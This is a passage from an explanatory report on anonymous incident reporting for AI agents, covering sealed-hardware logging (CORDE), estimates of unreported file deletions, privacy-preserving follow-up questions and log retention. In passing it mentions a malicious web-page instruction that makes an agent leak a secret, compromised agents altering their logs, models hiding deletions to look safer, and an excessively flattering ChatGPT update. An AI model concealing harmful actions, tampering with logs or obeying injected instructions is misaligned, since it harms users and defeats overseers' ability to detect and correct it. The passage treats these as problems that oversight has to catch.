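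Their system, CORDE, runs the agent in sealed hardware. Before sending anything out, it records the exact contents and recipient, and the user can inspect this record later. In their test, keeping the record made agent tasks take only 0.44% longer. Software on Ana's device could search such a record for things she had marked as secret and choose the code automatically. The report would be as anonymous as any other, but the record is another sensitive file. Software can also miss incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its logs, and that attackers who know how incidents are reported may design attacks that go unreported.

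Informal complaints can also miss failures that affect few people or are hard to show in a screenshot. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, about a week after users began complaining online. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts. They also note that posts can't show how common a problem is without data on how people use the system. The null reports help by giving the institute the number of active devices, though not the number of tasks each agent performed.

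To estimate how many incidents go unreported, the institute could have experts review volunteers' logs. Suppose they find 20 deletions and the volunteers had reported five of them. The reporting rate is then about 25%, so 400 reports suggest 1,600 deletions. With such a small sample, the true number could be from about 800 to 4,600. If there are 1,600 deletions a week among a million users, the experts would have to review a week of logs from about 12,500 volunteers to find 20. Only the volunteers would give up their anonymity to the reviewers.

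Even a trend can mislead if the reporting rate changes. A new model that deletes just as many files would look safer if it hid the deletions better, and worse if it openly admitted them.

### Asking an anonymous reporter a question

Suppose the institute wants to know what the agent was doing before it deleted the files. It can send the same multiple-choice question to every device, so that receiving it reveals nothing. Devices that reported the code send their answer in their next daily message, and the rest send null reports. With four possible answers, the result will be clear if there are 400 reporters, but with 12 it will be clear only if most of them give the same answer. If the 12 split evenly, each option gets three votes with a typical error of 1.4, and the institute can't tell which is the most common. Each question a reporter answers also adds 1 to the reporter's total ε.

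An open-ended question needs a channel for text, such as an Express mailbox. Several linked answers allow an intersection attack, but daily null messages slow it greatly. If 2% of devices are offline on any given day, ten linked answers still leave about 817,000 candidates. But each null message must be as long as a written answer, and the words of the answer can still identify the reporter.

CORDE lets the provider investigate an incident without reading the log. In the café example, the user gives the provider a short summary of the incident. An investigation agent inside the sealed hardware then examines the saved conversation and tells the provider that a malicious instruction on the web page caused the leak, without repeating the secret. The user can see exactly what the provider received. However, the provider knows which user asked for the investigation, so the user is not anonymous.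 This would suit an ordinary customer much better than an employee reporting their own company.

The log must also still exist when the investigator asks for it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's minimum retention period of six months may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually. If a device deletes its logs sooner to protect its user, the investigator will have no logs to examine.
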